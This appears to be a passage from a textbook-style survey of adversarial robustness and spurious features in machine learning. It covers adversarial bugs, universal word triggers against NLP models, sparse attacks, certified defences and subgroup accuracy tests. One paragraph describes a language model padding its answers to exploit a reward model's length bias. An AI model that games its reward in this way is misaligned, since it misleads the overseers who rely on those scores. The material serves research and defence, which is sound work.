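The brittle-feature account remains influential. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, calls reliance on such features the primary explanation of the vulnerability. But Ilyas and colleagues themselves noted that there could be other explanations, since another researcher had constructed attacks from which a network could learn nothing that generalized.

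In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call attacks of that kind *adversarial bugs* and measure how common they are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights. An attack that manipulates a predictive feature of the data should also affect these networks, while one that exploits a weakness specific to the original network should have little effect on them.

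The measure is the distance between the four networks' average output on the original picture and on the attacked one, divided by the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value of 1 means that the attack changed the average output as much as replacing the picture with a real one of the other class typically would. In the table, successful attacks with a value below 0.1 count as bugs. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained by *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which looks for weights that can change slightly without increasing the loss much.

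| Largest shift to any number | Accuracy, ordinary training | Bugs among successful attacks | Accuracy, sharpness-aware training | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Bugs account for most successes of the weakest attack, but for almost none of the successes of attacks at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but did not make the features harder to manipulate. The shift needed to manipulate them averaged 0.013 per number with or without it. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

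Networks with the same design might share a blind spot that has nothing to do with the data, and the measure would wrongly count it as a feature. Crawford and colleagues therefore repeated the mislabelled-pictures experiment. Training on ordinary attacks gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed wrong ones, somewhat below the original figures. Training on attacks that didn't affect the other networks gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. This supports the distinction, although they describe it as a matter of degree.

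The difference matters to an attacker who has no access to the target network or can't control what happens to the picture after the attack. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary attacks still produced the wrong label the attacker wanted. Attacks designed not to affect other networks still produced that label only 4% of the time, and the network returned to the correct label 86% of the time.

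### Words that change the answer on almost any input

In text, a spurious feature can be a single word, which anyone can reuse once somebody has found it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for *universal triggers*, short sequences of words that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input. The search used the gradients of a model they had full access to, but using a trigger requires neither that access nor expertise.

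One of their targets was SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of the second sentence. The table gives the accuracy of three models before the change and their average accuracy with the five most effective words for each label. They searched for these words using only the first two models.

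| Correct label | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.0% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

Some of the words were negations, which can change the correct answer as well as the model's. But ordinary nouns and adjectives worked about as well on the entailment pairs, so changes in meaning can't explain most of the effect.

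The words matched accidental patterns in the dataset. Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in the second sentences by its *pointwise mutual information* with each label, which compares how often the word and label occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}$$

The triggers ranked near the top for the label they produced. When the researchers chose three words only for their very high contradiction scores and added them to entailment pairs, one model's accuracy fell to between 1% and 4%. An attacker with a copy of the training data could therefore find effective words by counting, without seeing the model.

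Contradictions were much harder to change. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models use another shortcut, treating overlap between the two sentences as a sign of entailment. One fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair, but an attacker who writes a new second sentence for each pair might still exploit this shortcut.

Triggers for other tasks had less obvious causes. Three added words reduced a sentiment model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29%, even though the search excluded words that express sentiment. Triggers also made a model that answers questions about a paragraph give the attacker's chosen answer to nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. Words that often appear near real answers were not enough to reproduce this. The models seemed to select text of the right type, such as a name for a "who" question. When the researchers shortened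 each question to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time for all three kinds of question.

These models were from 2019, and the original triggers for sentiment models were ungrammatical. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can detect such text. Such checks offer limited protection, because *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced effective triggers that looked natural to people.

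### From spurious to exploitable

A spurious feature is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can change it. The SNLI shortcuts are easy to exploit because they depend on words, and anyone who writes a message chooses its words. A pneumonia detector that relies on a hospital's marker in an X-ray will fail at other hospitals, but a patient normally can't change the marker. This reliability problem becomes a security problem too when an attacker can edit the image files.

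Another model can also control the input. During training, a language model writes every word of the answers that a reward model scores. If the reward model gave higher scores to longer answers regardless of their quality, the language model could raise its score by padding its answers. Training itself would push the language model to exploit this shortcut, without any outside attacker. Anyone who submits text to an AI judge with the same bias could manipulate it in the same way.

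Removing an exploitable feature, which was part of BlackBerry Cylance's fix, may make the model rely more on another one. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) analysed linear models with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data equally well and training picks the one with the smallest weights.

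Suppose a model is trained on one example with a target of 2, in which a legitimate feature and two spurious ones all equal 1. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each feature. If the engineer deletes one spurious feature, the weights on the remaining two rise to 1, which gives an attacker who controls the other spurious feature more influence. Khani and Liang saw this in a network trained on photographs of celebrities. After they removed hair colour as a spurious feature, the network became less robust to changes in whether a person wore earrings. Removing spurious features can also lower accuracy, because they may carry information about legitimate features that the training examples don't cover.

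### Training against dense attacks can increase reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can shift reliance in a similar way. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of features. The core features determine the number, and the spurious ones only correlate with the core features. For normally distributed data, they proved that the average squared error under attack is

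$$\Big(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma + \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_*\Big)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error without an attack, $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget and $\lVert w \rVert_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. The best weights without an attack ignore the spurious features. When there is an attacker, using those features can be worthwhile if it reduces the dual norm by enough to make up for the extra error.

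Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature almost always have the same value, and a model needs a total weight of 2 across them. Putting all the weight on the core feature gives a dual norm of 2 under all three budgets. Splitting it equally reduces the dual norm to 1 if the budget limits total change and to 1.41 if the budget is Euclidean, because the attacker would now have to change both features to act on the full weight. Splitting doesn't help if the budget caps the change to each input, because the dual norm is then the sum of the weights, which is still 2.

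The cap can favour the spurious feature if that feature has a larger scale. Suppose its values are three times as large as the core feature's. A weight of 2/3 on it alone then produces the same score, and the dual norm falls from 2 to 0.67, so an attack of the same size can change the score only a third as much. In Moayeri and colleagues' simulations, training against the first two kinds of attacker increased reliance on spurious features, while training against a cap did so only when those features had a larger scale.

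They then tested 20 ResNets trained against dense attacks on ImageNet, half with a limit on the Euclidean size of the change and half with a limit on the change to each number. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. A network that relies on backgrounds is less accurate when the background comes from a random class. This drop in accuracy between same-class and random-class backgrounds was larger than for ordinarily trained networks in nine of the ten networks with a Euclidean limit and five of the ten with a per-number limit. For the ResNet-50 with the largest Euclidean limit, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training.

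On the waterbird and landbird pictures, 16 of the 20 adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background didn't match the bird. These included all ten networks whose adversarial training limited the changes to each image by Euclidean distance. The researchers trained only the last layer on these pictures, so the other layers were unchanged from the earlier adversarial training.

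Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which could have explained some of the losses. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy on two altered versions of ImageNet's task by its accuracy on ImageNet. When the pictures had added noise or blur, which leaves the background's connection with the object intact, the ratio was about the same for all networks. When the pictures showed household objects in unusual positions and places, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. This suggests that those networks rely more on backgrounds, though the unusual viewpoints may also have lowered their accuracy.

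The stronger effect of Euclidean budgets agrees with the theory. It also helps reconcile these results with those of Chalasani and colleagues, who found that training against small shifts to every input concentrated attributions on fewer inputs. When the change to each input is capped separately, spreading the weight across more features brings no benefit unless the extra features are hard to shift. A defender who trains against a Euclidean budget may get a network that resists small pixel changes but is easier to fool by someone who can choose where to photograph an object.

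A spurious feature can even help against an attack. In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red for five of the classes and slightly green for the other five, with some exceptions. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, and the gain was up to four times as large as on unaltered pictures. The test pictures kept the same connection between tint and class. If an attacker could have recoloured the pictures freely, the networks' reliance on the tint would have been a weakness.

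## Measuring how few inputs a decision rests on

A neural network's weights don't directly show how few inputs a decision rests on, so researchers measure this indirectly. They calculate how evenly the model's attributions are spread across the inputs, search for the smallest part of an input that produces the same decision, search for the fewest changes that reverse the decision, or prove that a given number of changes can't reverse it. These methods measure slightly different things, so their results for one model can differ widely.

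### Evenness of attributions

Melis and colleagues tested whether the evenness of attributions predicts how hard an Android malware detector is to evade. If it does, engineers could compare detectors without simulating attacks, which can take thousands of steps per app. Computing the attributions with gradient times input takes only one gradient calculation per app.

They used two measures of evenness. For the first, they sort the attributions $A_i$ by size and calculate the share $F(j)$ of the total that belongs to the $j$ largest. With $m$ attributions, the evenness is

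$$E_1 = \frac{2}{m-1}\Big[m - \sum_{j=1}^{m} F(j)\Big]$$

The first measure is 0 if one feature has all the attribution and 1 if all features have equal shares. It is almost exactly one minus the Gini index, which Chalasani and colleagues used to show that dense adversarial training concentrates attributions. The second measure, $E_2$, is the average size of the attributions divided by the size of the largest, the same ratio used for the evenness of weights.

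For example, if four features have attributions of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares $F(j)$ are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, so $E_1$ is about 0.58. $E_2$ is $8/(4 \times 4) = 0.5$.

The simulated attacker knew the detector and could only add features. Melis and colleagues calculated each app's robustness as the average of $e^{-\text{loss}}$ over attacks of increasing size, so it is close to 1 if the detector still recognises the malware after many additions. They trained five classifiers on both the Drebin data from 2010 to 2012 and the Tesseract data from 2014 to 2016, which has 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious apps. Four were linear, including Sec-SVM, which limits the size of every weight, and the fifth was a nonlinear SVM.

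Two pieces of Android malware illustrate the idea, one from the FakeInstaller family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and one from the Plankton family. The attributions are computed using gradient times input.

| Malware | Detector | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | Added features needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | Nonlinear SVM | 46% | 22% | 6 |
| FakeInstaller | Sec-SVM | 73% | 66% | 31 |
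| Plankton | Nonlinear SVM | 61% | 26% | 31 |
| Plankton | Sec-SVM | 63% | 53% | 39 |

For each app, the detector with more even attributions was harder to evade, but evenness is a poor guide to how many features an attacker must add. Sec-SVM's attributions were more even for FakeInstaller than for Plankton, yet FakeInstaller needed fewer additions. One reason is that evenness is a proportion. The largest attribution in each case implies that the detectors based their decisions on about 43 features of FakeInstaller and 205 of Plankton. Multiplying these counts by $E_2$ gives about 10 and 28 features for FakeInstaller and 53 and 108 for Plankton, which fit the last column better than the percentages do.

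In larger samples of malware, evenness and robustness were correlated for most classifiers. The table gives the correlations for gradient times input, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Classifier | Drebin, $E_1$ | Drebin, $E_2$ | Tesseract, $E_1$ | Tesseract, $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
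| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Integrated gradients gave identical results for the linear classifiers, as it must with a baseline of zero, and similar ones for the nonlinear SVM. The plain gradient didn't work. In a linear classifier it equals the weights, which are the same for every app, so its evenness can't show which apps are easier to disguise. For the nonlinear SVM, the correlation between the gradient's $E_1$ and robustness was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract, so on the newer apps robustness tended to be lower when the gradient was more even. Melis and colleagues note that the gradient also gives scores to features the app doesn't contain.

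Leaving out absent features helps, which is odd because those are the only features this attacker can add. The attributions probably predict robustness indirectly. In a linear detector, the number of features an attacker must add depends on the app's margin and on which features with negative weights it already has. Malware with many suspicious features tends to have both a large margin and evenly spread attributions, which would produce the correlation. An engineer with a linear detector doesn't need this indirect evidence, because they can find the exact number by adding up the most negative weights of the absent features until they cancel the margin.

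Evenness could be more useful for nonlinear detectors, where simulating attacks is slow, but this study included only one such detector. Melis and colleagues limit their conclusion to sparse attacks on yes-or-no features. The measures also ignore the sign of each attribution, so they have the same problem as the evenness of weights when attackers can only add features.

### Sufficient input subsets

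A *sufficient input subset* is a small part of the input that leads the model to the same decision when everything else is masked. For a picture $x$ that the model assigns to class $c$, the subset $S$ has to satisfy

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

where $f_c$ is the model's probability for that class, $x_S$ is the picture with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by an average value, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. The subset should also contain no more pixels than it needs.

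There are too many subsets of pixels to try them all, so the algorithm starts with the full picture. It tries masking each remaining pixel, finds the one whose removal lowers the probability least, and masks that pixel permanently. It repeats this until no pixels are left. The pixels masked last are the most important, so the algorithm then restores pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold. A picture with 1,024 pixels takes about half a million runs of the model.

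The same procedure works with a score instead of a probability, and it shows how models A and B from the earlier sections differ. To keep half its score of 10, A needs only one of the two inputs it uses, while B needs ten of its 20.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the method to image networks. For larger pictures they developed a faster version that uses the gradient to choose many pixels to mask at once, though it may return larger subsets than necessary. On CIFAR-10, the networks needed on average less than 5% of a picture, or about 50 pixels, to be 99% confident. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of a picture to be 90% confident, and the pixels were often near the border. The pixels for a pizza showed mostly the edge of the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light showed sky.

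Carter and colleagues then kept the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture that best supported the classification and masked the rest. A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of these masked pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of full pictures. Four people who saw 100 of the masked pictures got only 19.2% right, when guessing would give 10%. The researchers call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. A network trained to resist dense attacks also overinterpreted.

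Overinterpretation could be a flaw in the networks, which may give meaningless confidence scores for pictures unlike any in their training data, or the few selected pixels could actually predict the label. To find out which, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels and tested them on pixels selected from new pictures. The ResNet-18s reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 51.3% when the pixels were a random 5% of each picture. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical signals, which a network can use as shortcuts.

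The 95.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first network used the whole picture to select pixels that supported its own answer, in the test pictures as well as the training ones. The choice of pixels can therefore reveal the answer even if their colours don't. If a network always kept pixels at the top for dogs and at the bottom for cats, a second network could reach high accuracy from the positions alone. Carter and colleagues used the first network's predicted label instead of the true one, to avoid giving away the truth about pictures it got wrong. But its prediction was right about 95% of the time, so this did little to fix the problem.

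Another result suggests that the subsets depend on the network used to select them. A second ResNet-18, trained on full pictures in the same way as the first, correctly classified only 25.8% of the subsets selected with the first. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that CIFAR-10 contains many patterns that a network could learn to use. Accuracy would also be low if the search had found masks that exploit quirks of one network, much as an attack does. That explanation doesn't apply to the random-pixel result, which shows that 5% of a picture contains a good deal of real signal, but doesn't show that this signal is enough for 95% accuracy.

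Subset size may still be a useful warning sign. Correctly classified pictures had larger subsets than misclassified ones, even though the networks' lower confidence about the misclassified pictures should have made those subsets larger. Averaging several networks also increased subset size, as did randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing. For the ResNet-18, the deletions lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage.

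An attacker may have to change many inputs even when a small subset is sufficient for the decision. Suppose an alarm goes off if any one of 20 sensors detects smoke. During a fire, one sensor's reading is enough to set off the alarm, but someone who wants to silence it has to cover all 20. The method tests a subset by changing all the other inputs, whereas a sparse attack changes a few inputs and leaves the rest alone. The method also finds only one sufficient subset, although there may be others. On CIFAR-10, its original and faster versions often selected different pixels, and one network seemed to prefer the bottom edge only because of how the algorithm broke ties.

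### The smallest successful sparse attack

The number of inputs an attacker must change can also be measured directly, by attacking the model. The problem is to find the change $\delta$ with the fewest nonzero entries that makes the model wrong:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_0 \quad \text{where } f(x + \delta) \neq y \text{ and } x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. There are about two quadrillion ways to choose just five of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, and each number can take many values. Gradients don't help directly, because the count of changed numbers jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one changes.

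Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *$\sigma$-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With the paper's setting of $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. The search minimises the sum of these counts plus a loss that is at least 1 while the model is right and 0 once it is wrong. Each step follows the gradient, moves any number outside the allowed range back to its limit, and then cancels every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold rises when the model is wrong, which leaves fewer changes, and falls when the model is right. After 1,000 steps, the algorithm returns the successful attempt that changed the fewest inputs.

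The median for an undefended CIFAR-10 network was 5 changed numbers. For seven networks trained to resist dense attacks, the medians ranged from 10 to 15, and for two trained against $\ell_1$ attacks they were 20 and 32. An undefended ImageNet network also had a median of 5, out of about 150,000 numbers per picture. These figures count each pixel's red, green and blue values separately, so five changes affect two to five pixels.

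The medians also include pictures that the network got wrong before any attack, which count as needing zero changes. One ImageNet network trained against dense attacks had a lower median than the undefended network, at 3, but it also misclassified more ordinary pictures (about 37%, compared with about 23%). Its lower median therefore doesn't prove that its correct decisions were easier to reverse.

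An attack that fools a model with five changes gives only an upper limit on the number needed, because a failed search with four changes doesn't prove that four are too few. Cinà and colleagues' comparison shows that this limit can be far too high. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, their attack needed a median of 11 changes, while five older attacks had medians from 16 to 90. Another changed all 3,072 input numbers in the median case, and one failed on most pictures. An engineer who used only the attack with a median of 90 would have thought the network about eight times as robust as it appears under Cinà and colleagues' attack.

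The figure of 11 may be too high as well. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* fixed the number of pixels in advance, $\sigma$-zero and a similar attack failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 pictures as a combination of three other attacks. Although $\sigma$-zero was designed to find the smallest change, not to work within a fixed limit, the comparison shows that it misses many sparse attacks that exist.

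Testing a model with only one kind of attack is especially risky if the model was trained against that attack. Two networks trained against a gradient-based sparse attack withstood it on 75% to 84% of pictures, but a random search that doesn't use the gradient left only 35% to 61% correctly classified. In these networks, the pixels that looked most harmful according to the gradient tended to be the least harmful, so the gradient-based attack changed the wrong pixels.

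*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* avoids this by using the gradient only to suggest which pixels to swap, and accepting a swap only if the model's true loss gets worse for the defender. In a simplified calculation, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who can change 20 and needs ten of the helpful ones. If the gradient carries no information, so that its suggestions are random, an attack that accepts every swap succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps, while one that keeps only helpful swaps succeeds in about 300 steps. The paper's attack was significantly stronger than the combination of three attacks on 8 of 18 tests, and stronger or within one percentage point on 17.

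Even the exact minimum depends on the margin as well as on concentration. If 11 of model B's inputs are +1 and nine are −1, its score is 1, and a single flip brings it to the threshold because the positive and negative inputs almost cancel. The model still weights all its inputs equally.

### Provable bounds from random ablation

An upper limit from attacks is most useful together with a lower limit, which is a proof that no attack with a certain number of changes can succeed. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain such a proof by changing how the model makes its decisions. They create many copies of the input, each with all but $k$ randomly chosen pixels out of $d$ deleted. A network trained on such copies classifies each one, and the class with the most votes wins. Deleted pixels have a special code so that the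 network can distinguish them from black ones.

Suppose an attacker changes $r$ pixels. A copy that contains none of them is exactly the same as before, so its vote can't change. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the $k$ pixels of a copy, and $\binom{d-r}{k}$ of them avoid all the changed pixels. The probability that a copy contains at least one changed pixel is therefore

$$D = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

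In the worst case, the attacker controls the vote of every such copy, so the winning class can lose at most a share $D$ of all votes. If its original share is $p$, it still has a majority after the attack as long as

$$p - D > 0.5$$

For a digit image with $d = 784$ pixels, $k = 45$ kept and $r = 8$ changed, the fraction in the formula equals

$$\frac{739}{784} \times \frac{738}{783} \times \dots \times \frac{732}{777} \approx 0.62$$

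so $D$ is about 0.38, and the winning class needs about 88% of the votes. The largest number of changes this method can ever certify with $k = 45$ is 11, because at 12 changes $D$ exceeds 0.5 and even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

Keeping fewer pixels makes $D$ smaller but also makes each copy harder to classify, so Levine and Feizi tried different values of $k$. The last column of the table gives the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test images were certified. Misclassified images count as failures.

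| Dataset | Pixels per image | Pixels kept | Accuracy on intact images | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| MNIST | 784 | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

The random deletions behind the guarantee reduce accuracy slightly on digits but a lot on photographs. Without them, the same types of network reach about 93% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet. Each decision also takes 10,000 runs of the network. These runs cover only a sample of all possible copies, so the guarantee for each image holds with 95% confidence.

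Levine and Feizi also attacked their digit classifier, using 275 test images. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. Fooling the voting classifier on a typical digit therefore probably takes between 8 and 31 changes. The gap between 8 and 31 may exist partly because the attack misses successful attacks that change fewer pixels, and partly because the proof assumes that every affected copy votes as the attacker wants.

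This certificate applies only to the voting classifier, not to an ordinary network such as the one in CylancePROTECT. The voting classifier's decisions rest on many parts of the image by design, because each copy contains only a small fraction of the pixels. The method is therefore more a way to build a model that doesn't depend on a few inputs than a way to measure an existing one.

### Tighter bounds

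*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) proved that choosing the pixels for each copy more cleverly cannot improve the bound. The paper studied votes among models that each read $k$ of the input's features, and arrived at the same formula for $D$. If every voter reads at least $k$ features, then however the features are assigned, an attacker can find $r$ of them that affect at least a share $D$ of the voters. At each step, some feature must be read by at least the average number, per feature, of the voters not yet affected, so the attacker changes that feature and then looks for the next.

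Simpler assignments come close to this limit with far fewer voters. An engineer can divide 900 features among nine voters, 100 each, so that every change affects at most one voter. If all nine agree, four changes can't overturn the result. With the numbers from the digit example, such a division would let eight changes affect up to 46% of the voters instead of 38%. Mesterharm and colleagues used 25 voters to decide whether a printed character was italic. The error rate was about 6% on intact data, and they showed from the distribution of votes that changing any five features would raise it to at most about 10%.

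A better bound can come from looking at how the other votes are distributed. Levine and Feizi give a second condition that uses the share $p_2$ of the runner-up:

$$p - D > p_2 + D$$

With $D = 0.38$, a class with 85% of the votes fails the original test. It passes this one if the runner-up has only 5%, because the leading class keeps at least 47% while the runner-up can reach at most 43%. In practice, the advantage is smaller when there are many classes, because all their shares have to be estimated from the same sample.

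Box-NN, a classifier introduced in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024), certified more images than random ablation for most numbers of changed pixels on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Its guarantee is also certain, while random ablation's depends on sampling. But randomised smoothing, the family of methods that includes random ablation, still scales best to larger datasets and models, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

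The bound can also be too pessimistic if the attacker has less freedom than it assumes. A sticker on an object, for example, changes many pixels, but they are all next to each other. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applied the ablation bound to patches of 5 by 5 pixels and certified at most 7.6% of MNIST images and 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images, because the formula allows the 25 changed pixels to be anywhere in the picture. If each random copy kept a compact block of pixels instead of scattered ones, a small patch would affect fewer copies, because it can often miss the block entirely.

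## Finding spurious features by changing the input and watching the output

Researchers can test a model's behaviour to find out which features it uses and whether they are legitimate. Counting the inputs a decision depends on doesn't show either. The weakest tests compare the model's accuracy on different examples, and the strongest change one feature and record how the output changes.

### Accuracy by subgroup

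A bird classifier that relies on backgrounds should fail on birds in unusual places. Overall accuracy can hide this because such pictures are rare. Suppose an invented classifier sorts 1,000 pictures with these results:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 594 of 600 correct (99%) | 35 of 50 correct (70%) |
| Waterbird | 24 of 50 correct (48%) | 297 of 300 correct (99%) |

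The classifier gets 950 pictures right, or 95%, but only 48% of the waterbirds on land, slightly worse than a coin flip. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made one group for each combination of label and spurious feature, as in this table, and reported the accuracy on the worst group. The 48% is this *worst-group accuracy*.

They measured it for ordinary networks on three datasets. The first was the set of waterbird and landbird pictures. The second, CelebA, contains celebrity photographs, and the network had to recognise blond hair, which is much rarer among the men. The third, MultiNLI, has sentence pairs like those in SNLI, and its contradictions often contain a negation such as "never".

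| Dataset | Smallest group in the training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 pictures | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 pictures | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 entailments with a negation, of 206,175 pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9% for every group, so it did not reveal the problem. Average accuracy on new pictures revealed little more. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on the bird pictures early, the ordinary network averaged 93.8% but classified only 6.7% of its worst group correctly. A network trained to minimise the loss on its worst group, also stopped early, averaged 93.2% and classified 86.0% of its worst group correctly.

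Low worst-group accuracy shows that a model fails on a group, but not why. A network that has seen only 56 waterbirds on land might do badly on them even if it ignores backgrounds. The score also depends on which examples are in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the smallest group of bird pictures, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. The test also requires every picture to be labeled with its background as well as its bird, and most datasets have no such labels.

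### Training on part of the input

Each example in SNLI or MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. Nobody should be able to tell from the hypothesis alone whether the premise implies or contradicts it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. It reached 70% accuracy, about twice what guessing would give, while the same kind of model trained on both sentences reached 91%.

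The 70% result proves that the hypotheses contain shortcuts, which the crowd workers who wrote them left by accident. It doesn't prove that the model with 91% accuracy uses those shortcuts, because that model is a different one and has better evidence available. To test the 91% model, Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premises of 300 SNLI pairs by hand so that the correct answer changed but the hypothesis stayed the same. They chose pairs that had been answered correctly by simpler models, which are the most likely to depend on shortcuts. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and get the new pair wrong.

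The full model got about 73% of the rewritten pairs right, so it clearly uses the premise. Its accuracy was 90% on pairs that changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% on pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. The model may still partly rely on the hypothesis, or the rewritten pairs may be harder.

Rewriting sentences by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct answer becomes "neutral", and a model that still answers "contradiction" has ignored the premise. Deleting the premise would be less informative, because the model has never seen a hypothesis without one and might behave oddly for that reason alone.

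Elazar and colleagues applied this test to ten datasets and found that how much models relied on only part of the input depended on the task and the data. Unexpectedly, when they gave GPT-3 more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but it responded less often to a changed premise. The swap is an easy test to pass. A random premise usually shares few words with the hypothesis, so even a model that only checks for shared words would change its answer.

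### Shuffling and removing features

Shuffling a feature's values among the examples, much as Shah and colleagues did, works for any model with separate features. If $L$ is the loss and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is example $i$ with a shuffled value for feature $j$, the *permutation importance* of the feature is the average rise in the loss:

$$\nu_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

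Shuffling a feature can give misleading results when it is correlated with other features, because this creates combinations that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women, and its predictions for pregnant men are guesses because the data contains none.

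They demonstrated the problem with ten artificial features and a target that was a weighted sum of them. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) and neural networks both gave the two correlated features more importance than the other three with the same weight, and often more than a feature with a weight of 1.2. A linear model ranked the features correctly because it applies the same weights everywhere, including where it has no data.

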